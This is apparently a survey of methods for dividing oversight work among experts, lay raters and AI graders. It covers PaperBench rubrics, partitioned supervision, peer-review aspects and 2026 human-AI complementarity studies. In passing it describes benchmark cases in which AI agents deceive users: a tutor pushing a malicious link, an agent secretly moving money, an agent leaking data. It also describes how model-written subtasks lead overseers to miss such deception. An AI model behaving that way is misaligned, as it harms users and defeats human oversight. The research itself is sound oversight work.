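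An agent's trace has parts of both kinds. Rerunning the agent can test whether a correction works, but checking for earlier errors is more like looking for an omission. Suppose reviewers receive a summary of the first eleven steps, in which step 3 reads "downloaded the annual report." If the agent downloaded the wrong report, the summary omits the one fact that matters and still reads well. Correcting step 12 would not reveal the problem, because the run might then succeed whether or not step 3 was also at fault. Someone would have to correct step 3 as well and rerun the agent from there, but they would need the original trace to suspect that step.

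## Expert-written rubrics and parts assigned by expertise

Ought's experts had to write a new tree for every claim about a film, so each claim took more of their time. When many pieces of work have to meet the same requirements, experts can instead write the requirements down once, as a rubric, and other people or an AI model can then check each piece against it.

### A tree of requirements

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement at OpenAI to measure how well AI agents can replicate machine-learning research. The agent receives one of 20 conference papers and has to write the code and run the experiments from scratch. The researchers worked with each paper's authors to split the question of whether the agent replicated the paper into a tree of requirements. The 20 trees contain 8,316 requirements that a grader can judge individually, about 416 per paper.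 Graders use the same tree for every agent that attempts the paper, and the agent never sees it.

Each level of the tree describes the requirements in finer detail. As a diagram in *PaperBench* shows, the grader judges only the requirements at the bottom, and the scores then pass up the tree. Each higher node gets the weighted average of the nodes directly below it:

score of a node = sum of (weight × score) over the nodes below it ÷ sum of their weights

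Suppose a paper claims that a new training method gives a model a lower error rate than the standard method. An invented rubric for it has three branches, and two agents attempt the replication:

| Branch (weight) | Requirement (weight within the branch) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (4) | Builds the model (1) | Pass | Pass |
| | Implements the new training method (2) | Pass | Pass |
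| | Implements the standard method (1) | Pass | Pass |
| Experiments (3) | Trains with both methods on all five datasets (2) | Pass | Fail |
| | Measures errors on data kept out of training (1) | Fail | Pass |
| Results (3) | Reports an error rate for each method (1) | Pass | Pass |
| | Finds about the published difference (2) | Pass | Fail |
| Total | | 90% | 60% |

Agent A's branches score 1, 2/3 and 1, so its total is (4 × 1 + 3 × 2/3 + 3 × 1) / 10, or 90%. But it measured errors on the training data, which a model can memorise. Its error rates are therefore no evidence about either method, and the match with the published difference is a coincidence. Agent B scores 60% because it used only three of the five datasets and did not find the published difference, but its results are sound.

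Changing the weights is a poor remedy. The requirement that A failed would need a weight above 10 within its branch, instead of 1, before B overtook A. Even then, A would score nearly 75%. It is better to set the total to zero when work fails such a requirement, and to average only the other requirements. One mistaken answer could then give good work a zero, so the organiser should have several reviewers or an expert check that requirement. The problem is easy to miss in a tree with 416 requirements, because failing one of average weight lowers the score by only a quarter of a percentage point.

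Leaving out a whole branch can also hide a fatal flaw. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a cheaper version of the benchmark, which checks whether the code implements the method correctly but does not require running it. An agent could do well on that version without reproducing any results.

OpenAI gave the grading to a language model and, according to *PaperBench*, built a separate benchmark to test this judge. A summary of *PaperBench* by DAIR.AI, which runs courses on AI, reports that the judge had an F1 score of 0.83 against human experts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Suppose all requirements have equal weight and an agent really meets 21% of them, which was the best average score in the 2025 tests. A judge that passes every met requirement and some unmet ones could have an F1 of 0.83 and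 report a score of 30%, while a judge that fails every unmet requirement and some met ones could have the same F1 and report 15%. Averaging over hundreds of requirements doesn't remove such a bias.

### Non-experts with an expert's rubric

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, 2026) compared ways of giving a rubric to an AI grader and also tried a few human non-experts as graders. It used four sets of material that experts had already scored: school essays, long answers about biology, AI models' responses to harmful requests, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier.

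In the simplest method, the AI grader received the whole rubric and gave one score. Dev and colleagues split the rubric in two other ways. For biology and DNA orders, the grader judged one required item at a time, and the researchers added up the results. For essays and harmful requests, another AI model turned the rubric into a small tree of weighted criteria. These are the average distances from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale, for a large model and a small one:

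| Material | GPT-4.1, whole rubric | GPT-4.1, split | GPT-4o mini, whole rubric | GPT-4o mini, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| Harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 14.6 | 25.1 |
| Biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| DNA orders | 3.8 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 13.1 |

Splitting usually made the grades worse. The exception was biology, where grading item by item helped all three weaker models and hurt the two stronger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble handling many criteria at once. Most of the differences for biology are within the margin of error, but for the weakest grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%.

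The report's headline result is that the whole rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to a baseline of weaker AI graders. The distance from the experts is a separate measure, and for GPT-4.1 it was between 4% and 13% of the scale.

The poor results for essays and harmful requests are weak evidence against expert-written rubrics, because an AI model wrote the criteria and software chose the weights using 85 artificial examples. A person reviewed the criteria and changed nothing. Dev and colleagues think the weights probably fitted the artificial examples too closely, so the problem may be this particular split.

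The human pilot had six graders. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays after a short training exercise. Three research assistants, who had taken at most introductory biology in college, each graded all 48 biology answers by marking every item on the experts' list as present or absent. On average, the essay graders were off by about 0.8 points on a 1-to-6 scale, or 16% of its range. The biology graders were off by about 19%.

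GPT-4.1 was closer to the experts by 3 points on essays. On biology, its lead was a statistically significant 5.3 points in a simple comparison, but it fell to 1.5 points and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between individual graders. With three graders, one who is unusually good or careless can change the conclusion. The researchers calculated that the pilot could reliably detect only differences of at least 3.5 points for essays and 8 points for biology.

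A pilot of this size can show that the instructions are usable, that the work takes five or six minutes per item, and that non-experts can do it with some success, but not how well non-experts in general would do. Having each of the three people grade more answers would measure those three more precisely, but another three may perform quite differently. If graders' average errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval for the average of all such graders extends about 10 points either side of the average of three.

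The pilot also did not test splitting, because no group graded the biology answers without the list of items. It is unclear how much help the graders had. The main text mentions instructions that discouraged outside resources such as web searches, while the appendix says the researchers neither encouraged nor discouraged using the internet or AI tools.

### Where to cut, and who should do which part

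An expert who writes a rubric must decide how finely to divide the work and which parts need someone with more skill. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (Gandhi and Strubell, 2026) offers a model for both decisions. The paper is about annotation, which means marking up text according to fixed rules, such as labelling every name as a person or a company.

Their model estimates the mental load of a job by adding up four quantities for each subtask. These are the number of new things the annotator has to find (which they call centers), the number of possible outputs, the amount of text to read, and the number of categories to keep in mind:

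load = sum over subtasks of (w₁ × things to find + w₂ × possible outputs + w₃ × text to read + w₄ × categories)

The weights depend on the annotator, whether a person or an AI model. An organiser should split a job if the total load of the parts is no greater than the load of the whole.

A text of 100 words and 600 characters contains 5,050 stretches of consecutive words. Each could be a person, a company or neither, so there are 3^5,050 possible ways to label the text. When the task is split, one annotator first marks a single character inside each name and chooses its category, which leaves 3^600 possibilities. Someone else then marks where each name begins and ends. If no name is longer than 30 characters, that step has at most 465 possible answers per name.

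Gandhi and Strubell conclude from such examples that an organiser should separate finding things from describing them. Finding them should come first and go to the strongest annotator, because the later work depends on it. In their earlier work, splitting name labelling this way used annotators' time more efficiently, and an AI model needed only 100 to 200 example sentences to learn to mark the boundaries of names.

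They also show how a task can be split too far. If a text has 20 names and there are five categories, an organiser could replace 20 choices of category with 100 yes-or-no questions, one for each pairing of name and category. Each question is simpler, but annotators have to reread the same passages repeatedly and still have to find all 20 names.

The equivalent advice for a failed agent is that an expert should propose step 12 as the error and less experienced reviewers should answer the questions about it. But the model is a poor guide to which of those questions are hard, because it counts possible outputs and leaves out ambiguity, as Gandhi and Strubell acknowledge. "Would the run have succeeded if someone had corrected step 12?" has only two possible answers, so the model rates it as little work, however hard it is to answer. The number of outputs can also be so large that it dominates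 the other three quantities unless its weight is almost zero.

Once the organiser has chosen the subtasks, Gandhi and Strubell propose testing every annotator on a sample of each and giving each subtask to the cheapest one who is good enough. With invented figures, the test might go like this:

| Subtask | Lay reviewer | Junior reviewer | Expert | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose the faulty step | 40% for $5 | 65% for $15 | 85% for $40 | 80% |
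| Check whether later steps relied on it | 88% for $3 | 92% for $8 | 95% for $20 | 85% |

The expert proposes the step and a lay reviewer checks it, which costs $43 per run instead of $60 for an expert who does both. If the budget is only $30, the procedure is to look for a cheaper annotator whom the expert could train, and pick the affordable combination with the highest total accuracy.

That last step is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that a trained annotator is as accurate as the teacher, so a junior reviewer taught by the expert would count as 85% accurate before anyone had tested her again. It also adds up the accuracies of the subtasks, which is reasonable if the answers are combined in a weighted average, but not if every answer has to be right. In that case, accuracies of 99% and 61% add up to more than 79% and 79%, but result in fewer true claims being accepted (60% against 62%).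 Gandhi and Strubell report no trial of the whole procedure.

### Specialists who can only rule an option out

Sometimes nobody available can answer a question, but several people can each judge one possible answer. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease but not know what the illness is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

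They suggest software faults as one application. Suppose an AI system has examined several hundred failed runs and named one of four components as the source of each fault. Four engineers each know one component. For each run, the organiser picks one engineer at random and asks whether the fault began in her component. If she says yes, the organiser knows the correct answer. If she says no, the organiser can rule out her component and check whether the AI system chose it.

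Let K be the number of options and A the AI system's accuracy. Consider the runs in which the engineer said no:

1. If the system's answer is right, it can't be the ruled-out option.
2. If the answer is wrong, it is one of K − 1 wrong options. The ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of these, so the two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1).
3. The system therefore chooses the ruled-out option at a rate of r = (1 − A)/(K − 1).
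4. Solving for A gives A = 1 − (K − 1) × r.

If the system chose the ruled-out component in 21 of 300 such runs, r is 7%, and its accuracy can be estimated as 1 − 3 × 0.07, or 79%, without anyone knowing the source of any of the 300 faults.

The second step assumes that the organiser is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. Drawing an engineer at random satisfies this assumption, provided that the engineers answer correctly, but asking people to rule out the most tempting wrong option would break it. If the system chose that option in half of its mistakes, r would rise to 10.5% and the estimate would drop to 68.5%, even though the system's accuracy had not changed.

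Specialists' mistakes also matter, because the formula multiplies them. If engineers wrongly clear their own component in 10% of the runs where it was at fault, some of the system's right answers look like mistakes, and the estimate falls from 79% to about 72%. Engineers may well have a motive to say the fault lies elsewhere. Yin and colleagues mention biased and uncertain answers as topics for further work.

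A ruled-out option also carries less information than a correct answer. The variance of the estimate is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n from n ruled-out options, compared with A(1 − A)/n from n correct answers. Matching the precision of correct answers therefore takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many ruled-out options. For four options and an accuracy of 79%, that is about 3.5 times as many, which may still be cheaper if experts who know the full answer are rare. For 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71 times as many.

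Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on multiple-choice questions with known answers. With 300 ruled-out options per test (120 for the smallest), the average of three runs came within about one percentage point of the accuracy on the full set in three of five comparisons, and within about four points in the other two. Single runs were much less reliable, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points on one test. This fell to 1.6 points when the researchers added correct answers and gave more weight to the more precise estimate. The method did badly on a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, estimating accuracy at 11%, compared with 19% based on the correct answers.

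The ruled-out options also served as feedback for software that designs AI agents automatically, and the resulting agents did better than ones people had designed. But in all these experiments, software generated the ruled-out options from the known answers. No cardiologist or engineer took part, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how often real specialists are right when they rule something out.

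The method measures accuracy over many cases but doesn't settle individual ones. After one engineer rules out a component, three possible sources remain. An organiser could ask all four engineers and choose the component that none of them ruled out, but this works only if the fault had a single source and that source is on the list.

### Which parts need a person at all

An AI model can give a cheap first answer to every part of a question, so the organiser has to decide which parts a person should also judge. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this choice for scientific peer review in *When Should Humans Step In?*. They split the assessment of a paper into ten aspects, including clarity, originality and the rigour of its claims. Using 3,408 papers submitted in 2019 and 2021 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they tried to predict each paper's average reviewer score from AI scores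 for all ten aspects and human judgements of only a few.

It would seem natural to send people the aspects on which the AI model is least certain or furthest from human opinion. Tan and colleagues derive a different rule. In its simplest form, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

value = (effect on the final score)² × variance of the part of the human judgement that the AI scores cannot predict

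A person's judgement is most useful on questions where the AI model predicts it poorly and the answer strongly affects the final score. If the model overrates every paper's clarity by the same amount, a person doesn't need to judge clarity, because a constant error is easy to correct. A person can add much more if the model gives every paper nearly the same score for originality. Suppose human judgements of originality differ from the model's predictions with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each unit changes the final score by 3 points. For the paper's discussion of related work, the standard deviation is 0.3, but each unit changes the score by only 1 point. The value of asking a person is then 3² × 0.2² = 0.36 for originality and 1² × 0.3² = 0.09 for related work. The person should therefore judge originality, even though the model predicts human opinion better there.

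The AI models were poor reviewers on their own. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini for a decision, it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. These are the average errors of several predictions on a scale from 1 to 10, all with GPT-5-mini:

| Basis of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| AI model's own overall score | 1.87 |
| AI scores for ten aspects, combined by a statistical model | About 0.70 |
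| Human judgements of all ten aspects | 0.481 |
| AI scores, plus human judgements of three aspects | 0.475 |

Three human judgements combined with the AI scores were therefore about as informative as ten human judgements alone. Picking the aspects at random raised the error by 0.08 to 0.17 when people judged two or three of them. Sending people the aspects on which human and AI were expected to disagree most was also clearly worse than following the rule.

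When limited to three aspects, the rule chose rigour of claims and evidence, originality, and significance for every paper. A fixed list included for comparison contained the same three, so it did equally well. For this kind of work, an organiser may need to do the calculation only once and can then use the resulting list for every paper.

The study shows how much of an existing human review the organiser could do without, but it doesn't test a review in which different people judge different aspects. Tan and colleagues used an AI model to extract the human judgements from old reviews, whose writers had considered the whole paper and given it an overall score. To reduce the overlap between the judgements and the overall scores, the researchers also used one reviewer's judgements to predict the average score of the others. Human judgements on three aspects then closed 89% to 95% of the gap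 between using the AI scores alone and adding all ten human judgements, compared with 94% to 98% in the main analysis.

The reference answer is the reviewers' average score, so the rule repeats the reviewers' omissions. It never selected ethics at any tested budget, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed ethics. Tan and colleagues recommend that a conference decide in advance which aspects a person must always judge, regardless of the calculation.

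They don't claim that the method saves time, because a reviewer has to read most of a paper to judge even one aspect of it. A reviewer also has to read most of an agent's trace if the only question left for her is whether an earlier step was decisive.

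## Questions divided between an AI and lay raters: two studies of 2026

Tan and colleagues used old reviews to decide which parts of an assessment need a person. In two experiments in 2026, a language model made that decision separately for each question. It split the question into parts, answered those it was confident about and sent the rest to lay reviewers recruited online, whom both papers call raters.

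### Sending people what the model is unsure of

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected questions about facts, science and long stories, as well as transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 69% of the main test questions right, while a majority vote of three unaided raters got 50%. The researchers tried splitting questions only where help seemed most needed. They took the 10% of questions on which the model was least confident from most sets, and the bottom 20% from a set of reasoning puzzles. This left 191 questions, 69 for tuning and 122 for testing.

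Each question went through four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini split it into subtasks, 8.86 on average.
2. It answered every subtask and rated its own confidence from 0 to 1.
3. A rater had to answer the subtasks with a confidence below 0.8, which were 20% of the total, or fewer than two per question. The rater could also correct the others.
4. GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a verdict.

No fixed rule, such as "all must hold", combined the parts, so the model that chose them also determined the overall answer. The 59 raters were lay people who earned £15 an hour and could search the web.

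GPT-5-mini was unsure about these questions as a whole, but its average confidence in the subtasks it kept was 0.94. If each of seven independent answers has a 94% chance of being right, all seven will be right about 65% of the time. But the model working alone got only 38% of the test questions right, and the split procedure got 30%. Either many of the confident answers were wrong, or answering the subtasks correctly was not enough to answer the question. In both cases, the raters did not receive all the parts that needed attention.

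### A few questions behind each percentage

Xu and colleagues report large changes for some sets of questions, compared with raters who answered the whole question unaided. The counts behind them are small:

| Set | Test questions | Raters alone, correct | Split, correct | Model alone, correct | Split minus raters alone, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | +25 |
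| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist academic questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | +18 |
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 | +10 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | −2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 | −41.7 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 0 | 6 | −57 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | −17 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −100 |
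| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 | −6 |

Overall, splitting did worse than either the raters or the model alone because of the three deception sets. On the other 105 questions, the split procedure got 36 right, the raters 34 and the model 32, which is too close to show an advantage for any.

The gain on QuALITY is weak evidence about dividing work with people, because raters had to answer only 0.5% of the subtasks. GPT-5-mini answered the rest, and the result was the same as when it worked alone. The 25-point gain mostly reflects how much better the model was than people at finding details in a long story. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks helped by focusing attention on the relevant passages, but the model scored just as high without any subtasks.

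The FACTS Search results are better evidence for splitting. The questions chain several facts together, such as identifying a politician from two events in the year he took up a post. The model was unsure about nearly half of the subtasks, each of which a rater could look up separately. The split procedure did better than both the raters and the model, but it beat the raters by only two questions. When each rater's result was counted separately, instead of the majority of three, accuracy rose from 32% to 49%. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam also came from questions that people could turn into searches, but there were only two such questions, one of them about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata.

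On GPQA Diamond, most questions required weighing several expert constraints at once, such as when working out a molecule's structure. The one success was a question about a step-by-step chemical synthesis. In some of the failures, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.9 and sent none to the raters, but still reached the wrong verdict.

The fall of 41.7 points probably overstates the harm. By mistake, the correct answer was always listed first, and unaided raters chose the first option 38% of the time on GPQA, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice sets. This may have inflated their score. A drop from six correct answers to one is also weak statistical evidence. Even if no question changed from wrong to right, a test counting only the questions whose result changed would give a p-value of 0.06.

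For some reasoning puzzles, the splitting itself was faulty. GPT-5-mini translated each person's statement into formal logic with complete confidence, but included no subtask for solving the resulting puzzle. This left the hard step to the final combination, where no rater could help. Mai and colleagues had warned that this might happen when subtasks are too simple.

### The question nobody asked

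The task in the deception sets was to judge whether an AI assistant's behaviour in a transcript was suspicious. GPT-5-mini instead split the topic of the conversation into subtasks. In one transcript from Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening, and the model produced ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In a SHADE-Arena transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model wrote 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks and answered all of them itself.

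Web of Lies came closer, because the model checked the false claim the assistant was promoting. But the two subtasks the model sent to raters were about sources and possible motives. According to Xu and colleagues, the split left out the question of deception in all three sets. The raters could still see the original question on screen, but their job was to answer the subtasks.

The reported accuracy of 0% therefore measures the verdicts that GPT-5-mini composed at the end, not how well people detect deception. Three raters worked on each of the 17 questions, and all 51 resulting verdicts were wrong. That is strange for a yes-or-no question, since random guessing would get about half right. Always answering "not suspicious" would also do better, unless all 17 transcripts were deceptive, and about a third of the transcripts in the full sets were honest. Many of the verdicts probably summed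 up the advice about gardening or payments instead of answering yes or no. Xu and colleagues do not say what the verdicts looked like.

Sending raters the subtasks on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence could not have corrected this. Raters had to answer only 2% of the subtasks for SHADE-Arena and 4% for Hidden Agenda, because GPT-5-mini had high confidence in its answers about spreadsheets and gardens. Many of those answers may well have been right. Its confidence in its verdict on a whole transcript did not help either, because on the three deception sets that confidence was about as likely to be higher for a wrong verdict as for a right one.

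A model could likewise split the question about a failed agent into subquestions that don't answer it. Given the claim that step 12 caused the failure, it might ask what the company's revenue was, how to calculate growth and which table contains the figures. Raters could answer all of these correctly without anyone judging whether the agent's mistake caused the failure. This split would leave out all of the conditions, whereas the organiser in the earlier example of an incomplete split forgot one of four.

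Xu and colleagues propose telling the model what kind of task it is splitting and requiring it to include the step that decides the answer. For deception, they also suggest abandoning subtasks and showing raters the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

### Did the raters see the model's answers?

Xu and colleagues contradict themselves about whether raters saw the model's answers. In their description of the method, they say that raters saw the model's proposed answer to each subtask, on a screen that marked confident answers with a green badge and highlighted the ones that needed help in orange. But in their analysis of the results, they write that raters answered the subtasks without seeing the model's answers. The raters probably did see them, since the description of the screen is more specific.

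Another group of raters saw the model's two most likely answers to the whole question. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model got right on its own, but by only a statistically insignificant 5 points on those it got wrong. Raters who answered subtasks showed no such difference, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their not having seen the model's answers. If they did see them, that explanation is wrong.

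The deception sets also distort the comparison. They supplied 14 of the 46 questions that the model got right by itself, and every split verdict on those 14 was wrong. Splitting therefore appears only 36% accurate on the questions the model could answer, but it was 52% accurate on the other 32. The low figure reflects the missing question about deception and is not evidence that raters were thinking independently of the model.

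### A second attempt with the purpose made explicit

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to keep the focus on the original question. The two studies share some researchers, but the new experiment was much larger, with 3,957 questions, 416 raters and 35,613 judgements. The questions included whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous task, and which of two replies a user had preferred.

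Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, split each question into subtasks. It stated the overall objective and explained how each subtask related to it. It answered each subtask several times, and its confidence was the share of those answers that agreed. The software filled in the confident answers, which the rater could edit, and left the others blank. If a subtask remained unresolved, the model could split it further before combining the answers for the rater to review. A committee of three raters then decided each question by vote.

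In the second study, the subtasks seem to have preserved the evaluation question. On SHADE-Arena, where every split verdict in the first study was wrong, committees with subtasks were right 72% of the time and unaided committees about 61%. On Liars' Bench, another set about deception, the figures were 48% and 47%. The explanation of relevance may have made the difference, but the researchers had also changed the model, the screen and the way raters took part in the final answer.

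Over all questions, committees were right 62.5% of the time unaided and 64.5% with subtasks. Shi and colleagues then separated the questions that Gemini answered correctly on its own from those it got wrong. Per 1,000 questions, their percentages work out as follows:

| | Gemini right (634 questions) | Gemini wrong (366 questions) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided committees, correct | 492 (77.6%) | 133 (36.2%) | 625 |
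| Committees with subtasks, correct | 565 (89.1%) | 80 (21.8%) | 645 |

The committees with subtasks gained 73 correct answers where Gemini was right and lost 53 where it was wrong. The small overall improvement therefore came with a large loss of the judgements an organiser most needs from people, those that correct the model.

Simple deference would produce nearly the same pattern. If committees had copied Gemini's answer on 40% of questions, regardless of whether it was right, and judged the rest unaided, they would have been right on 22% of the questions Gemini got wrong and 87% of those it got right. The actual figure for the questions Gemini got right was slightly higher, so the subtasks may have helped committees a little in recognising good answers, but copying alone could explain most of the change. Such copying would barely affect the overall score because the committees and Gemini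 were about equally accurate to begin with.

Subtasks can seriously reduce accuracy on some cases even when the average looks acceptable. Committees judging detailed plans for a household robot became more willing to let the robot go ahead when they used subtasks. Their accuracy rose on safe plans but fell on unsafe ones, from 89.7% unaided to 84.9% with subtasks.

### How a filled-in answer can steer a rater

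On CulturalBench, a set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini answered 96% of subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had no blank subtask. Shi and colleagues conclude that raters mostly reviewed the model's answers instead of supplying missing ones. A rater who approves the filled-in answers repeats any mistakes in them, so raters' errors become correlated with the model's.

The researchers give an example in which a user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. Raters had to choose between two replies. Reply A discussed the worry and ended with a question, while reply B opened with generic reassurance and then used much the same text. The original user preferred A, and so did all three unaided raters. Gemini's subtasks included these, with the answers filled in:

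- Which reply offers more empathetic and detailed reassurance? B.
- Do both use the same text in the middle and at the end? Yes.
- Which is better overall? B.

All three raters with subtasks chose B. The first question was worded as if reassurance mattered most. The answer to the second could have counted against B, whose only distinctive part was generic, but the final answer did not reflect it. The third repeated the whole question, which had already been answered. Stating the purpose of each subtask does not prevent leading questions, because they can still be relevant.

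In another example, answers filled in by Gemini misled the raters even though Gemini alone answered the question correctly. The question was which Danish film director was born 24 years after a certain kind of musician and 60 years after a film producer, and the answer was Nicolas Winding Refn. When Gemini split the question, it filled in different starting facts for different raters, such as the name and birth year of a possible producer, and each rater arrived at a different wrong director. Refn's name had come up for one of them in the first round, but with too little confidence for the software to fill it in, and the later subtasks led away from it.

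Errors in the reference answers complicate such cases. In another choice between two replies, Gemini's subtasks included the objection that one reply mentioned a film the user had never brought up. Raters with subtasks rejected that reply, although the original user had preferred it. Their choice was reasonable given what they could see, because Shi and colleagues had left out the earlier part of the conversation, where the film may well have come up. In a SHADE-Arena case, raters seemed to have relied too much on the model's warning, but the researchers then read the transcript and found that the agent had leaked data. The label apparently recorded whether the agent's sabotage had succeeded rather than whether the agent had behaved suspiciously.

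### What the comparison can't establish

Shi and colleagues describe their results as observational comparisons, not measured effects of the subtasks. They ran a separate study for each kind of help on Prolific, a recruitment website, and have no record of assigning people to the studies at random. The groups could therefore have differed in ability. For the household-robot questions, only 11 people gave all 1,920 unaided ratings, about 175 each, whereas 43 people worked with subtasks. A few careful raters in the smaller group could account for part of the difference.

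The same pattern appeared in a third group, which saw up to three possible answers to the whole question, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, about as much as it fell with Gemini's subtasks. Both groups saw a model's answers before giving their own, which is a more likely cause of the loss than splitting. Because each kind of help used a different model, the study can't show whether subtasks were better or worse than a list of answers.

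"Gemini wrong" also refers to the answers Gemini gave on its own, not to what it filled in for a particular rater. On the factual and cultural questions, Gemini could search the web when it worked alone but not when it split a question into subtasks. It could answer a whole question correctly and still give a rater wrong facts, as in the example of the Danish director. The results might have been different if the subtasks had always passed on Gemini's own verdict.

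Two data-processing problems had at first produced much larger errors, and the researchers corrected both before calculating the results above. For some questions, the unaided group included ratings from before the study's software existed, which made its committees larger. On one set they averaged more than seven people, compared with about three for the others, and larger committees vote more accurately. On CulturalBench, the software discarded 26% of unaided ratings because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none from the group with subtasks, whose form accepted only valid answers. That difference had created most of the subtasks' apparent advantage on CulturalBench.

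### Simply consulting the model

A simpler alternative to subtasks is to show people the model's answer and its reasons and let them decide. *Confirmation bias* calls this open consultancy and describes even a basic form of it as hard to beat reliably. It reports two studies in which people knew that a model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two answers to choose from, and GPT-3.5 was right on three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they discussed the questions with the model, but they would have reached 75% by always agreeing with it. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but the people who read them were right more often on questions where the model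 was wrong.

The second study comes closer to splitting a judgement into subtasks. Its 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of smaller questions to look up, which GPT-4 had written and ranked by importance, but nobody filled in the answers to these. For a translation into Lojban, for example, the list began with the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

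People given GPT-4's lists of questions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them, and the difference was not significant. Always agreeing with GPT-4 would again have scored 75%, without the roughly 16 hours of research each person did. Experts had judged that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one of its questions would probably point a non-expert towards the right answer. But often fewer than half of the questions on a list did so, and people still had to recognise which ones mattered and interpret what they found. Blank subtasks therefore remove one reason to defer to the AI, but they do not make a hard question easy.

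*Confirmation bias* also casts doubt on Bowman and colleagues' good results with an unreliable chat assistant. Its reanalysis found that on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to be right. Some of the benefit may have come from people answering when they already knew the answer and deferring to the assistant when they did not, which works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

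The results of Shi and colleagues are more encouraging on one point, because committees with subtasks did slightly better than they would have by always agreeing with Gemini, the model that wrote the subtasks. On the 3,163 questions kept for testing, the committees were right 66.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for Gemini alone, a statistically significant difference. But Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, so an organiser could have done as well by using Sonnet and hiring nobody. Neither of the 2026 studies included a group that openly consulted the model that wrote the subtasks, so neither shows whether subtasks are better than a plain conversation with it.

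### Keeping a judgement that is independent of the model

Unaided raters were valuable even though they did slightly worse than either model on the test questions, because their mistakes overlapped less with the models' mistakes. In seven of the eight sets, they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did. Someone who always knew which answer to believe would have been right 79% of the time when choosing between Sonnet and the raters, compared with 75% when choosing between Sonnet and Gemini.

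Neither study found a good way to choose between the AI's answer and the lay raters' answer to each question. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of question sets, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. Most of the missed opportunities were in question sets about deception and safety, where a model could give the same wrong answer five times in a row and so appear certain. In Xu and colleagues' study, people were right and the model was wrong on 85 of 952 test questions, but the rule chose the human answer on only nine of those 85.

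Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. They also cite a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. Under this approach, someone reviewing a failed agent would first decide whether step 12 was wrong, then see the passages the model selected as relevant, and see the model's answer last or not at all. Neither 2026 study tested subtasks in this form.

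## Finding the step that made an AI agent fail

Researchers have also split the question of why an agent failed into smaller questions, using language models as the reviewers. They tested whether reading a trace in pieces makes the decisive error easier to find, but not whether non-experts could do the reading.

### A definition and one failed run

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, study teams of AI agents in which one agent acts at each step. They write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replacing that action with a correct one, and leaving all earlier steps as they were, gives a modified run τ′. The mistake is decisive if the correction turns failure into success:

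Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the reviewer has to find the earliest.

*Scope Delineation Before Localization*, by Sun, Li and colleagues, describes a team of AI agents that had to find the volume of a fish bag, as calculated in the University of Leicester paper "Can Hiccup Supply Enough Fish to Maintain a Dragon's Diet?" At step 4, the web-browsing agent extracted incomplete data from the paper. At step 22, the agent coordinating the team issued a warning, but the run failed.

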